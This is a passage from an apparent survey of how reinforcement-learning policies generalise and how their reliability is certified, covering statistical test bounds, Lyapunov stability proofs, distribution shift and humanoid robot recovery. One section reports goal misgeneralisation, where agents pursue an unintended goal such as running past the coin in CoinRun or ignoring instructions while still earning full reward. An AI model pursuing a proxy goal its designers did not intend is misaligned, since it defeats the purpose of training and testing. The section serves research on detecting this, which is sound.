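1/(2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δp(1−p)/(1−2δ).

For a small δ and moderate n, this bound is much tighter than the general bound of Richens and colleagues. In one comparison at n = 100, it was 0.67% and theirs was 5.31%. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so for large n the older bound is better. Richens and colleagues also derive a separate estimate for small δ whose error falls almost as fast as 1/n.

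Designers can use the method to decide which goals to trust an agent with. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The test needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can check an agent in a simulator but not in an environment whose dynamics are unknown.

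### Why a finite table falls behind

In the world-model theorem, the environment is fixed and the goals get longer. We can also let the environment grow, which shows why memorising start–goal pairs can't work indefinitely. Suppose an agent looks up its next action in a finite table by start state, goal and the history so far, and takes a default action if there is no entry.

The table has entries for only a finite number of pairs, K. On every other pair the agent takes the default action throughout. If there are M pairs altogether, its average probability of success is at most

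K/M + (average success of always taking the default action).

As M grows, K/M falls to zero, and the table does no better than its default action.

For example, suppose the agent moves on a square floor, every pair of cells is equally likely to be the start and goal, and the default is to go north. The default succeeds only if the goal is the start cell or lies directly north of it. If the table covers a million pairs, the bounds are as follows.

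| Floor | Pairs | Share in the table | Success of always going north | Bound for the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 100% | 5.5% | 100% |
| 100 × 100 | 100 million | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

By contrast, the rule "reduce the difference in rows, then the difference in columns" works for every pair of start and goal on an open floor of any size. An agent that keeps beating every default action as the number of pairs grows must apply at least two different actions to unlimited numbers of cases, so its policy has to exploit some regularity. This conclusion is much weaker than the world-model theorem's, because the regularity may be crude and the agent need not know any transition probabilities.

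### Competent agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent can also learn to act competently from every new start state while pursuing a goal its designer didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The classic demonstration, from the early 2020s, used the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully, passed the coin and ran on to the end. Because the two goals coincide in every level of the original kind, training on more of those levels would not have helped, and testing on new ones would not have revealed the problem.

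This makes it important to predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests this in small mazes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, producing 96 more agents. Every episode used a new maze, so all 108 agents had to cope with unfamiliar layouts. Finally, they placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran each of the 276 possible pairings of 24 objects 100 times. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that never occurred in training.

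The training did not determine which of two new objects the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young modelled each agent's choices by giving every object a score and assuming that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced the agents after the second stage.

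A simple model explains much of this. It gives each feature a value, adds up the values of an object's features, and assumes that training raises the values of the current goal object's features until their total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
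| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross already has a value of 2 because of its shape. The second stage only has to add 2, which it splits between "black" and "cross". "Red" keeps its old value, the shared feature "cross" gains value, and "black" gets half the value it would have had without the first stage. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. In this example, the red cross ends up with a value of 5 and the black cross with 4, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it trained on most recently.

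The full model lets some features be easier to learn than others and training on one feature affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effects of order properly. All the agents used the same kind of network and algorithm in the same kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each one only once.

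To detect goal misgeneralisation, a designer has to test start states in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle. Training on such levels removes the ambiguity, but only between goals that the designer has thought to separate. Supplying the goal as an input isn't enough either. If the training instruction for a scene always names the same object, a policy can earn full reward by fetching that object and ignoring the instruction. Some of the robot models that Fei and colleagues tested behaved much like this.

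## Certifying a finished policy

After training, the designer can draw new start states from ρ and run the finished policy from them. These start states had no influence on the policy, so the bound for a policy fixed in advance applies, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. A few hundred start states can then be enough, whereas the union bound for a million parameters required about 1.1 billion.

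### Counting successes

When each episode either succeeds or fails, an exact calculation can replace Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes. The probability that 299 independent episodes all succeed is 0.99^299, or 4.95%, and it is lower if the policy fails more often. A tester who sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This calculation requires each episode to start from an independent draw from ρ.

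The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to tests with some failures. After s successes in m runs, the lower bound on the success rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(m,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(m−i) = β,

where i runs from s to m and C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of m. The left-hand side is the probability of s or more successes when the true rate is p, and β is the risk of error that the tester accepts, 5% in the example. For 900 successes in 1,000 runs, the bound is 88.3%, compared with 86.1% from Hoeffding's inequality. The difference is greater for very reliable policies. After 299 successes in 299 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives only 92.9%, because it allows for more variation than a policy that nearly always succeeds can have.

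A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. Certifying a smaller failure rate takes proportionally more runs. With no failures, it takes 2,995 runs to certify a rate below 0.1% and about 3 million to certify a rate below one in a million.

The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If a policy fails 1% of the time and the tester repeats the 299-run test 20 times, there is a 64% chance that at least one test shows no failures. Stopping as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem. Sequential tests solve it by correcting for repeated checks of the data, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them to robot scores that aren't simply success or failure. If the designer retrains the policy because of failures in the test, the next test needs new start states, since the old ones have influenced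 the policy.

### The next episode and the next condition

The 299 runs give a guarantee about the next episode, which begins from a newly drawn start state and could fail because of that state or bad luck along the way. But, as on the floor of 100 cells, a failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread across start states. This matters if each robot will spend a year in a single warehouse, because a 1% failure rate could mean that every robot occasionally drops a box or that one robot in a hundred never works.

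Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the policy's expected performance in the next condition it meets. They call each condition a task. Tasks can differ in initial conditions as well as in physics, rewards and goals, so a task corresponds to whatever part of the start state stays the same while the policy is in use, such as the warehouse layout.

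To measure expected performance in each condition, the tester needs repeated runs in each. For predicting the next episode, however, repeated runs are less useful than the same number of runs in separate conditions. Suppose a policy always fails in 1% of conditions and always succeeds in the rest. If the tester runs it once in each of 300 conditions, the chance of missing the problem is 4.9%. With three runs in each of 100 conditions, the chance is 36.6%.

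### A certificate in two layers

To use Schnitzer and colleagues' method, the tester chooses a required level of performance, B, and looks for a lower bound on the share of conditions in which the policy reaches it:

1. Draw n conditions independently from their distribution.
2. Run the policy m times in each. From these runs, calculate a lower bound on expected performance that is wrong with probability at most β. For success rates this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For other returns it can be Hoeffding's bound or the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when returns vary little.
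3. Count the conditions whose lower bound is below B. Call this number k.
4. Treat these k conditions as failures, along with a few others in case their lower bounds are wrong, and calculate what share of all conditions could be failures.

Their main theorem makes the last step precise. Let K be the number of the remaining n − k lower bounds that have to be correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy reaches B in at least a share 1 − ε of all conditions, where ε solves

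If a share ε of all conditions are bad, the probability that at most n − K of n conditions are bad equals δ/(n + 1) minus the probability that fewer than K of the n − k bounds are correct.

The right-hand side is the allowed probability of error, split between the risk that too many of the lower bounds are wrong and the risk that the sampled conditions were unusually easy. Dividing δ by n + 1 applies a union bound over the possible values of K, so the tester can try every K and keep the one that gives the smallest ε. The tester must choose β before seeing the results.

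The theorem gives the following shares for δ = 1% and β = 0.01% when every lower bound is at least B. The last column shows the simpler calculation that would apply if the tester knew the exact expected performance in every sampled condition.

| Conditions sampled (n) | Certified share of conditions | If performance were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 91% |
| 250 | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.5% |

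If 25 of the 250 conditions fall short of B, the certified share drops to just under 80%.

While n limits the share, m limits how high B can be. A policy that never fails in 100 runs under a given condition gets a lower bound of 91.2% for that condition, and one that never fails in 1,000 runs gets 99.1%. Reducing β to one in a million lowers the 99.1% bound only to 98.6%, and with 250 conditions it raises the certified share from 94% to 95%.

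This is close to the high-probability guarantee defined at the beginning. If a policy succeeds in at least 95% of runs in some condition, its gap there is at most 0.05, because no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. But the converse doesn't hold, because a condition in which no policy could succeed has a gap of zero and still counts against the policy in the test.

Schnitzer and colleagues first checked their certificate on an example where they could calculate the right answer. An agent must take five steps along a row of cells. At each step it slips with probability p, and a slip ends the episode. The condition is p. The agent succeeds with probability (1−p)^5, which is 95% for p = 0.01 and 77% for p = 0.05. They drew 250 slip probabilities from a known distribution, ran the agent 1,000 times with each, and asked for 99% confidence. The certified share was close to the true share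 and stayed below it, as it should.

They then tested trained policies in three harder environments. Cheetah and Walker are simulated running and walking robots whose mass and body size varied between conditions. In Zones, the agent receives a formal instruction about which areas to visit or avoid, and in what order. No exact answer exists for these environments, so they ran each policy 10 million times to get a reference value. The certificates, averaged over ten repetitions, never exceeded this value and came closest to it where the policies were most reliable.

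The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables describe the state. An earlier method by some of the same researchers estimated the environment's transition probabilities first, and its guarantees became much weaker when they enlarged a grid world. The new certificates were about as tight on the large grid as on the small one.

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) had already presented learning algorithms with guarantees for new environments from the same distribution. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, that analysis assumes the policy's performance in each sampled environment is known exactly, as in the last column of the table. In practice the tester has only estimates, and treating them as exact can make the certified guarantee too strong.

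The same two layers occur when training language models, where the prompt is the start state. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) splits the error in a measured score into error from sampling prompts and error from sampling answers to each prompt.

All these test-based certificates assume that future conditions come from the distribution that the tester sampled.

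### Certificates without a separate test

New conditions can take a lot of work to create, for example when someone has to build an obstacle course for each one. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) instead derive a guarantee from the training environments. They use the PAC-Bayes approach described earlier, so the guarantee weakens as training moves the distribution over policies further from the prior.

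Majumdar and colleagues' training method directly minimises the upper bound on expected cost in new environments. A change to the policies that improves results in the training environments is therefore worthwhile only if the improvement outweighs the penalty for moving further from the prior. The bound is already available when training ends. They applied the method to obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and to a small drone that flew through different arrangements of real obstacles.

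This is an average guarantee, so it still allows a policy that always crashes in a few environments. The bound also includes a penalty for moving away from the prior. Testing the policy on new environments avoids that penalty, so it may give a tighter bound if the designer can get them.

### Testing physical robots

Tests of physical robots often consist of a few dozen runs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which policy A succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). If every true success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is still an 11% probability that B is better. The Clopper–Pearson lower bounds at 95% confidence are 62% for A and 42% for B.

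Reliable comparisons take many more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. With that many trials, a test with a 5% false-positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

How the tester chooses the initial conditions matters as much as the number of trials. The results apply to ρ only if the tester draws the robot's pose and the objects' positions at random from ρ, for example by having a computer pick them before each trial. An operator who sets up the scene by hand may unintentionally put the pancake where the robot usually manages to flip it. Using the same draws for both policies also makes the comparison fairer, much as PEGASUS runs every policy on the same scenarios.

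According to the survey, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* criticizes how robotics papers report initial conditions, numbers of trials and success criteria. Without the initial conditions, a reader can't tell which start-state distribution a success rate refers to.

Trials may also be dependent because they share an operator or a setup, or because the robot works continuously. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job begins from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. Its developers argue that the statistical unit should then be the whole run rather than the job, unless the analysis accounts for the dependence between jobs. Suppose a robot does 50 jobs in each of 20 runs, and in one run it blocks its own path during the third job. The 47 failures that follow all have the same cause, so the test gives closer to 20 independent observations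 than 1,000.

### How a Lyapunov function proves that every start succeeds

On a floor of 100 cells with deterministic moves, running the policy once from each cell shows whether it works from all of them. A pendulum has infinitely many combinations of angle and speed, so no finite number of runs can cover them all. Control theorists instead use a Lyapunov function to prove that the policy succeeds from every state in a region.

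A Lyapunov function E assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step while the policy is in control. (Control theorists usually write V, which stands for value here.)

For example, suppose a controller changes the distance x from a target to 0.5x + x³ at each step. With E(x) = x², E falls whenever 0.5 + x² is less than 1 and x is not zero. This one inequality covers the infinitely many nonzero start states between −0.707 and 0.707. From 0.6, the distance shrinks towards zero through 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. From 0.8, it grows to 0.91, 1.21 and 2.40. The set of states from which the system converges to the target is called the region of attraction.

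A number can keep falling without approaching zero, so the proof needs one more step. If E and the laws of motion are continuous, then across the band of states where E lies between 0.01 and 0.49, the drop in E per step has a smallest value, which is about 0.0074 in the example. The state must leave this band within 65 steps (0.48/0.0074, rounded up). It can't leave at the top because E never rises, so E must fall below 0.01. The same argument works with any other small positive number in place of 0.01.

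Some proofs also guarantee a minimum rate at which E shrinks. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires E to shrink by at least a fraction κ at every step. If κ is 1%, E falls below a hundredth of its initial value within 459 steps.

In practice, a computer program checks that E falls throughout a box of states. This doesn't prove that every start in the box succeeds, because the state might leave the box while E is falling, and the program hasn't checked what happens outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, handle this with a larger box that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the inner box. Let c⋆ be the lowest value of E in the outer box but outside the inner one. If the system starts in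 the inner box with E below c⋆, the next state also has E below c⋆, so it must be in the inner box too. The same holds at every later step, so the system stays in the inner box and converges to the target.

This guarantee holds for every state in the box with E below c⋆, however rarely ρ produces it. If success means getting within some small distance of the target, with no penalty for delay, the gap is zero for all of these states.

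### Training a controller together with its proof

When the controller is a neural network, researchers usually cannot write down a suitable E by hand, so they train a second network to represent it. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) searched for the two networks together and checked them with mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can record which units of the network are switched on.

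Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure shows how such training works:

1. Train the controller to imitate a linear controller that works near the target.
2. Train E to fall under this controller.
3. Train both networks together. Every ten rounds, search for states where E rises instead of falling, and add them to the training data.
4. Divide the box into cells and have a verifier calculate an upper limit on the change in E within each cell. If the limit is negative in every cell, the proof is complete. Otherwise, return to step 3 with the problem states that the verifier found.

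Skipping the first two steps is risky because training both networks from random settings often fails. They build most of their versions of E so that it is automatically zero at the target and positive elsewhere, which leaves less to prove.

Step 4 can cover infinitely many states because the verifier works with ranges. In the example with E(x) = x², if x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the next distance is between 0.264 and 0.375. E is at least 0.16 now and at most 0.141 afterwards, so it falls for every x in this range. If x is between 0.2 and 0.6, E is at least 0.04 now and at most 0.266 afterwards. E also falls throughout this range, but these bounds are too loose to prove it. The verifier therefore has to use branch and bound, which splits the range into smaller pieces and checks each one.

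Splitting the state space into cells takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables. Dividing the range of each variable into 20 parts gives 400 cells for two variables and 25.6 billion for eight.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reduced the computation needed for training by using quick searches for counterexamples and leaving full verification until the end. Shi and colleagues point out that even after training removes the counterexamples the search finds, the verifier's bounds may still be so loose that it has to split the region a huge number of times.

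They therefore train the networks to tighten the verifier's limits directly. Their method keeps a list of cells that cover the whole region and splits the difficult ones as training proceeds. The verifier then starts from these cells instead of the undivided region. For a simulated drone with an eight-variable state, verification took 0.8 hours with the cells from training but hadn't finished after 12 hours without them. The earlier method needed 8.9 hours to verify a region less than a hundredth of the size.

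### What sizes of system these proofs have reached

Shi and colleagues report the volume of the region they certified for each system. Dividing that volume by the volume of the box they searched gives the shares in this table.

| System | State variables | Share of the box certified | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 88% | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
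| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 58% | 3.3 minutes | 3.0 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 8% | 49 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1% | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds |
| The same drone with an estimated state | 8 | 0.1% | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours |

The first two rows are for the versions with a stronger motor or steering. In the last row, the controller doesn't receive the drone's full state and has to estimate it, so the proof must also cover errors in the estimate.

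The small shares understate how far the certified regions extend, because the share of volume shrinks quickly as variables are added. A smaller box that reached 46% of the way to the edge in each of six dimensions would also fill only 1% of the volume. The controller may also succeed from many states outside the certified region. But a start state drawn uniformly from the six-variable box would fall outside that region 99% of the time.

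Other recent work covers systems of similar size. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) enlarged the certified region for systems with two to four variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended the certified region outwards ring by ring, without retraining, and tested their method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reaches ten variables, although without a controller. Its largest system models an epidemic in ten connected groups, and the proof shows that the infection dies out from every initial level. Its E is made of flat pieces. The program can confirm that E is positive on a piece by checking only the corners, and it can process the pieces in parallel. The ten-variable proof took 77 seconds. A rival tool, FOSSIL, exceeded the one-hour limit on every version with eight or more variables.

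The time needed depends on how complicated the system's motion is, as well as on the number of variables. A robot arm with two joints, four variables and a neural controller has more complicated motion, and it took Yarbrough and colleagues 53 minutes. Its E had 3,010 pieces, compared with 107 for the epidemic. They also prove that checking whether an E of this kind is valid is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

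*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) deals with systems subject to disturbances, such as gusts of wind, whose maximum size can depend on the system's state. It covers six systems. According to its conclusion, the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of variables and may become impractical.

Most of these proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, because E falls by so little there that numerical errors interfere with the proof. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within a millionth of a unit, while some rival methods exclude a radius of about 0.1 on their own scale. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that such a proof may show that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges to the target.

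A proof also applies only to the model of the system that the verifier receives. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for a drone whose motion is represented by a small neural network. A proof shows that the controller stabilises the drone as modelled by this network, but whether it stabilises the real drone depends on how accurately the network predicts the drone's motion.

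### Testing and proof compared

| | Fresh test runs | Lyapunov proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know or have | Independent draws from ρ and a way to run the policy | A mathematical model of the system, with limits on any disturbances |
| What the designer gets | A minimum success rate, or a minimum share of conditions, at a chosen level of confidence | Arrival at the target from every state in a region |
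| What it costs | About 3/ε runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε | Computation that can grow exponentially with the number of state variables |

A proof is the better choice when a rare failure would be disastrous and the system is small and well understood. It is no use for a robot that works from camera images in unfamiliar kitchens, because nobody has an accurate model of all the images the kitchens could produce. A test can still be informative there, but it reveals the start states the policy fails from only if they happen to come up.

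A designer can also combine the two. Suppose the designer has proved that a controller succeeds from every state with E below some level, and wants to know how much of ρ this covers. The designer can draw 299 start states from ρ and calculate E for each, without running the controller. If all 299 are in the certified region, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of episodes will begin there. If some are not, the designer can test the controller from those states or try to extend the proof to them.

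## Shifted start states, missing resets and states with no way back

In use, start states often follow a different distribution, ρ′, from the one sampled in testing, and a certificate from test runs then no longer holds. For example, a delivery robot may move to a hillier town, or its owner may switch it on in a kind of room that wasn't tested. Unlike simulated robots, physical robots can't be returned to a start state instantly, and some of their mistakes are permanent.

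### How much a change of distribution can cost

If we know roughly how ρ′ differs from ρ, two bounds limit the damage. One uses the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of a start state:

average gap under ρ′ = Σ (ρ′(s)/ρ(s)) · ρ(s) · gap(s) ≤ max over s of [ρ′(s)/ρ(s)] · average gap under ρ.

If the average gap was 0.02 and no start state has become more than 10 times as likely, the new average gap is at most 0.2. High-probability guarantees weaken by at most the same factor, so a policy with a large gap on at most 1% of draws from ρ has one on at most 10% of draws from ρ′.

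The other bound uses the total variation distance, half the sum of |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)| over all start states. This is the share of probability that has to move between states to turn ρ into ρ′. Changing an episode's start state changes its expected return by at most the range of possible values, so the policy's average value changes by at most that range times the total variation distance.

The following bounds on the new average gap are for the floor of 100 equally likely cells, where the learned policy fails from two cells and the best policy fails from none.

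| New start states | Largest ratio | Total variation distance | Bound from the ratio | Bound from the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells come up 10% of the time each, the others equally often | 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only 50 of the cells come up, equally often | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 10% of episodes start outside the floor | Infinite | 0.10 | None | 0.12 |
| All episodes start outside the floor | Infinite | 1 | None | 1 |

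If the policy fails only from the two cells in the first row, the average gap is exactly 0.20, so we can't lower either bound without knowing where the policy fails. The ratio gives the better bound when ρ′ narrows to part of the floor, and the distance does when a few episodes start somewhere new. When all episodes start somewhere new, neither bound rules out the policy failing in every episode.

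A Lyapunov proof needs no such correction, but the designer has to check again how many episodes start inside the certified region.

### Training near the goal and starting far away

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) proves a bound that can still be informative when training and test starts share no states. In its main example, which resembles the children's game of hot and cold, an agent searches an endless grid for a goal without seeing its own position. After each move it learns only whether it got closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, while test episodes start up to 50 steps away.

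The agent's recent moves and their results show roughly where the goal lies. The right response to them is the same at any distance, whereas a table of the right moves for positions near the goal would be useless 50 steps away. Mustakim and Lehnert therefore assume that the agent uses an abstraction, a function that sorts histories of moves and results into groups called abstract states, and that it treats all histories in a group alike. In this game, eight abstract states, one for each direction of travel, are enough for the agent to find the goal in close to the shortest possible time.

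Suppose a policy is the best one for the abstract version of the training task. From the test starts, its average gap is at most

1/(1−γ) · Σ (approximation error + estimation error).

Approximation error arises when an abstract state groups together histories that lead to different rewards or next states. Estimation error arises when an abstract state behaves differently in training and in the test. If every abstract state behaves the same in both, the estimation error is zero, however far apart the training and test start states are. The sum in the theorem has two terms, one for the errors along the best policy's path from the test starts and one for the errors along the learned policy's path.

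Small errors can still make the bound very loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the only error is that the transition probabilities of each abstract state differ by a total of 0.01 between training and test. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the maximum possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the maximum is 100, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for certifying a policy.

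Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate it with an agent that remembers only its last few moves and their results. They listed all the short sequences that can occur within a fixed time from the training starts, and counted how often each move was best after each sequence. The agent chooses its moves in proportion to these counts, or at random if its current sequence isn't on the list. When the agent started 50 steps from the goal, a memory of four steps worked best. One or two steps contained too little information about the direction of the goal. With longer memories, the agent increasingly ran into sequences that never occur near the goal, and so moved at random.

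Training therefore has to cover the abstract states, and some choices of start states prevent this. In another example, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is to the left or the right. Training from one nearby start on each side is enough for starts at any distance on both sides, but training from two starts on the same side is not, because the agent never sees the other sign.

The theorem takes the abstraction as given. Mustakim and Lehnert chose the memory rule themselves, calculated the policy from the agent's true positions instead of learning it by trial and error, and left learning abstractions to future research. The error terms in the bound also depend on where the agent goes from the test starts, so a designer who knows nothing about those starts can't calculate the bound.

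### Variety and volume in robot data

When no abstraction is known, designers usually try to collect data from as many situations as possible. Felix and Yanase (2026) argue in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* that robotics data lacks variety more than volume, and that variety comes from having many independent contributors. If each of K contributors covers a given situation with probability q, the chance that all K miss it is (1−q)^K. If q is 1%, that chance is 37% with 100 contributors and 5% with 300. If q is 0.01%, it is still 97% with 300.

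This formula counts the situations the data covers. It doesn't predict how well a robot trained on the data would perform, or compare adding a new contributor with collecting more data from an existing one. Felix and Yanase present their claim as a hypothesis and report no experiment that tests it. They also have a stake in the answer, because they are building the robot and data-sharing platform they recommend.

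The measurements they cite are stronger evidence. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained robots on human demonstrations of four tasks: pouring water, placing a computer mouse on its mat, folding towels and unplugging a charger. They ran more than 15,000 tests on physical robots. For the first two tasks, they varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations. Performance in new environments with new objects kept improving as they added environments and objects. Adding demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. With 32 pairs, success rates in eight new environments were between 85% and 92.5% across the four tasks.

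These results support the claim about environments and objects, but they don't test whether the number of contributors matters. They also suggest that high reliability would take far more variety. On the mouse task, the robot scored 0.93 out of 1 with 32 pairs. Lin and colleagues extrapolate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many, but they didn't test this prediction.

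### Practising without resets

Many training methods require returning the agent to a start state thousands of times. If a physical robot is learning to open a door, someone has to close the door after every success. Researchers therefore study agents that learn in a single long run without resets, although they still evaluate the finished policy from the usual start states.

Ordinary algorithms do much worse in this setting. Once the robot has opened the door, it can't practise opening it again unless it also learns to close it. A common solution is to train two policies that take turns. The forward policy does the task, and the backward policy takes the robot to a state from which the forward policy can try again.

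Earlier methods trained the backward policy to return to the usual start states. Sharma and colleagues train theirs to reach states like those in a few demonstrations of the task, including both easy starts near the goal and hard ones far from it. They base this choice on Kakade and Langford's mismatch ratio, since demonstrations show which states a good policy visits.

Their method, called MEDAL, works as follows:

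1. Run the forward policy until it reaches the goal or runs out of time, and improve it using the task's own reward.
2. Run the backward policy from wherever the forward policy stopped.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability C(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations and not from the backward policy.
4. Improve the backward policy using the reward −log(1−C(s)), and return to step 1.

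The reward is 2.3 for a state that the classifier rates as 90% likely to be from a demonstration, and 0.1 for one rated as 10% likely. As the backward policy improves, the states it reaches become harder to distinguish from those in the demonstrations. Ideally, the classifier's output, C, ends up at 0.5 for every state.

Sharma and colleagues tested MEDAL on three simulated tasks that give a reward only for success. It did at least as well as earlier methods on all three, and improved the success rate by more than 40% on the hardest, where every other method failed completely. MEDAL needs demonstrations, and these tests don't show how it would do on a physical robot.

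Training without resets may even make a policy more robust. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that policies trained with resets to a narrow range of start states were more sensitive to disturbances than those trained without resets. This is probably because an agent without resets has to continue from whatever state it ends up in.

### Mistakes that are final

A backward policy can only undo reversible changes, so it can close a door but not mend a broken glass. Suppose an agent without resets faces two identical doors, one leading to a reward and the other to a pit with no way out. Whichever door it tries, it has a 50% chance of ending up in the pit, and no learning algorithm can improve those odds. With resets, the agent would fall in at most once before it knew which door to take. Theories that assume a communicating environment don't address this problem.

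Such a mistake shows up in the gap only when the tester starts episodes from the state in front of the doors. The gap is zero for episodes that start inside the pit, as it is in the walled-off maze.

An unrecoverable mistake does little harm in a simulator, because the designer can end the episode. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes training in which about 15% of the simulated robots start in randomised poses. If a robot fails to recover within three seconds, the simulator resets it, which avoids long runs in unrecoverable states. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which poses are hopeless, but the time limit may cut off some slow recoveries that would have succeeded.

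Ideally, a robot would also recognise when it was close to a state it could not recover from. According to *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), most learned recovery policies do not represent this explicitly. The paper proposes using classical balance analysis, which already provides such information.

### Teaching humanoid robots to get up

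Whether a robot can recover from a fall depends partly on what it has learned. In the relay tests of walking robots, a fall ended the episode. Physical robots have often been unable to continue on their own after a fall. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and 25 of those falls required human help.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, which treats the fallen robot as a start state. They dropped a simulated Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid, from half a metre with random joint angles and let it settle for ten seconds. They repeated this to collect 20,000 poses with the robot on its back and 20,000 with it on its front, then used half of each set for training and the rest for evaluation.

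Training a robot to get up in a single stage, with all the restrictions that a physical robot needs, failed completely. Training was therefore split into two stages. In the first, a policy learned to get up from one standard pose, with almost no limits on speed or force. In the second, another policy learned to follow that movement at an eighth of the speed, using smooth and gentle actions, from varied poses and on varied terrain. If the robot was lying on its front, a separately trained policy first rolled it onto its back.

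The varied poses made a large difference in simulation, as these success rates from new poses show.

| Task | Trained on varied poses | Trained on one pose |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from the back | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Rolling from front to back | 94.4% | 37.3% |
| Getting up from the front | 92.1% | 30.3% |

Across six kinds of terrain, a physical G1 robot got up from its back in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 41.7% with the manufacturer's controller. It rolled from its front onto its back in 98.3% of attempts, which the manufacturer's controller can't do. If the two steps fail independently, the robot would get up from its front about 77% of the time. It sometimes fell because it had poor footing on a grassy slope or slipped on snow.

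Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the physical robot. He and colleagues trained one version with a simplified model of the robot's body. It got up from 94% of poses in a simulator with the full body model, but failed all five trials on a real flat floor. They attribute the failures to differences between expected and actual contacts. An earlier method got up from 99% of front poses in simulation, but its movements were too jerky and forceful for a physical robot.

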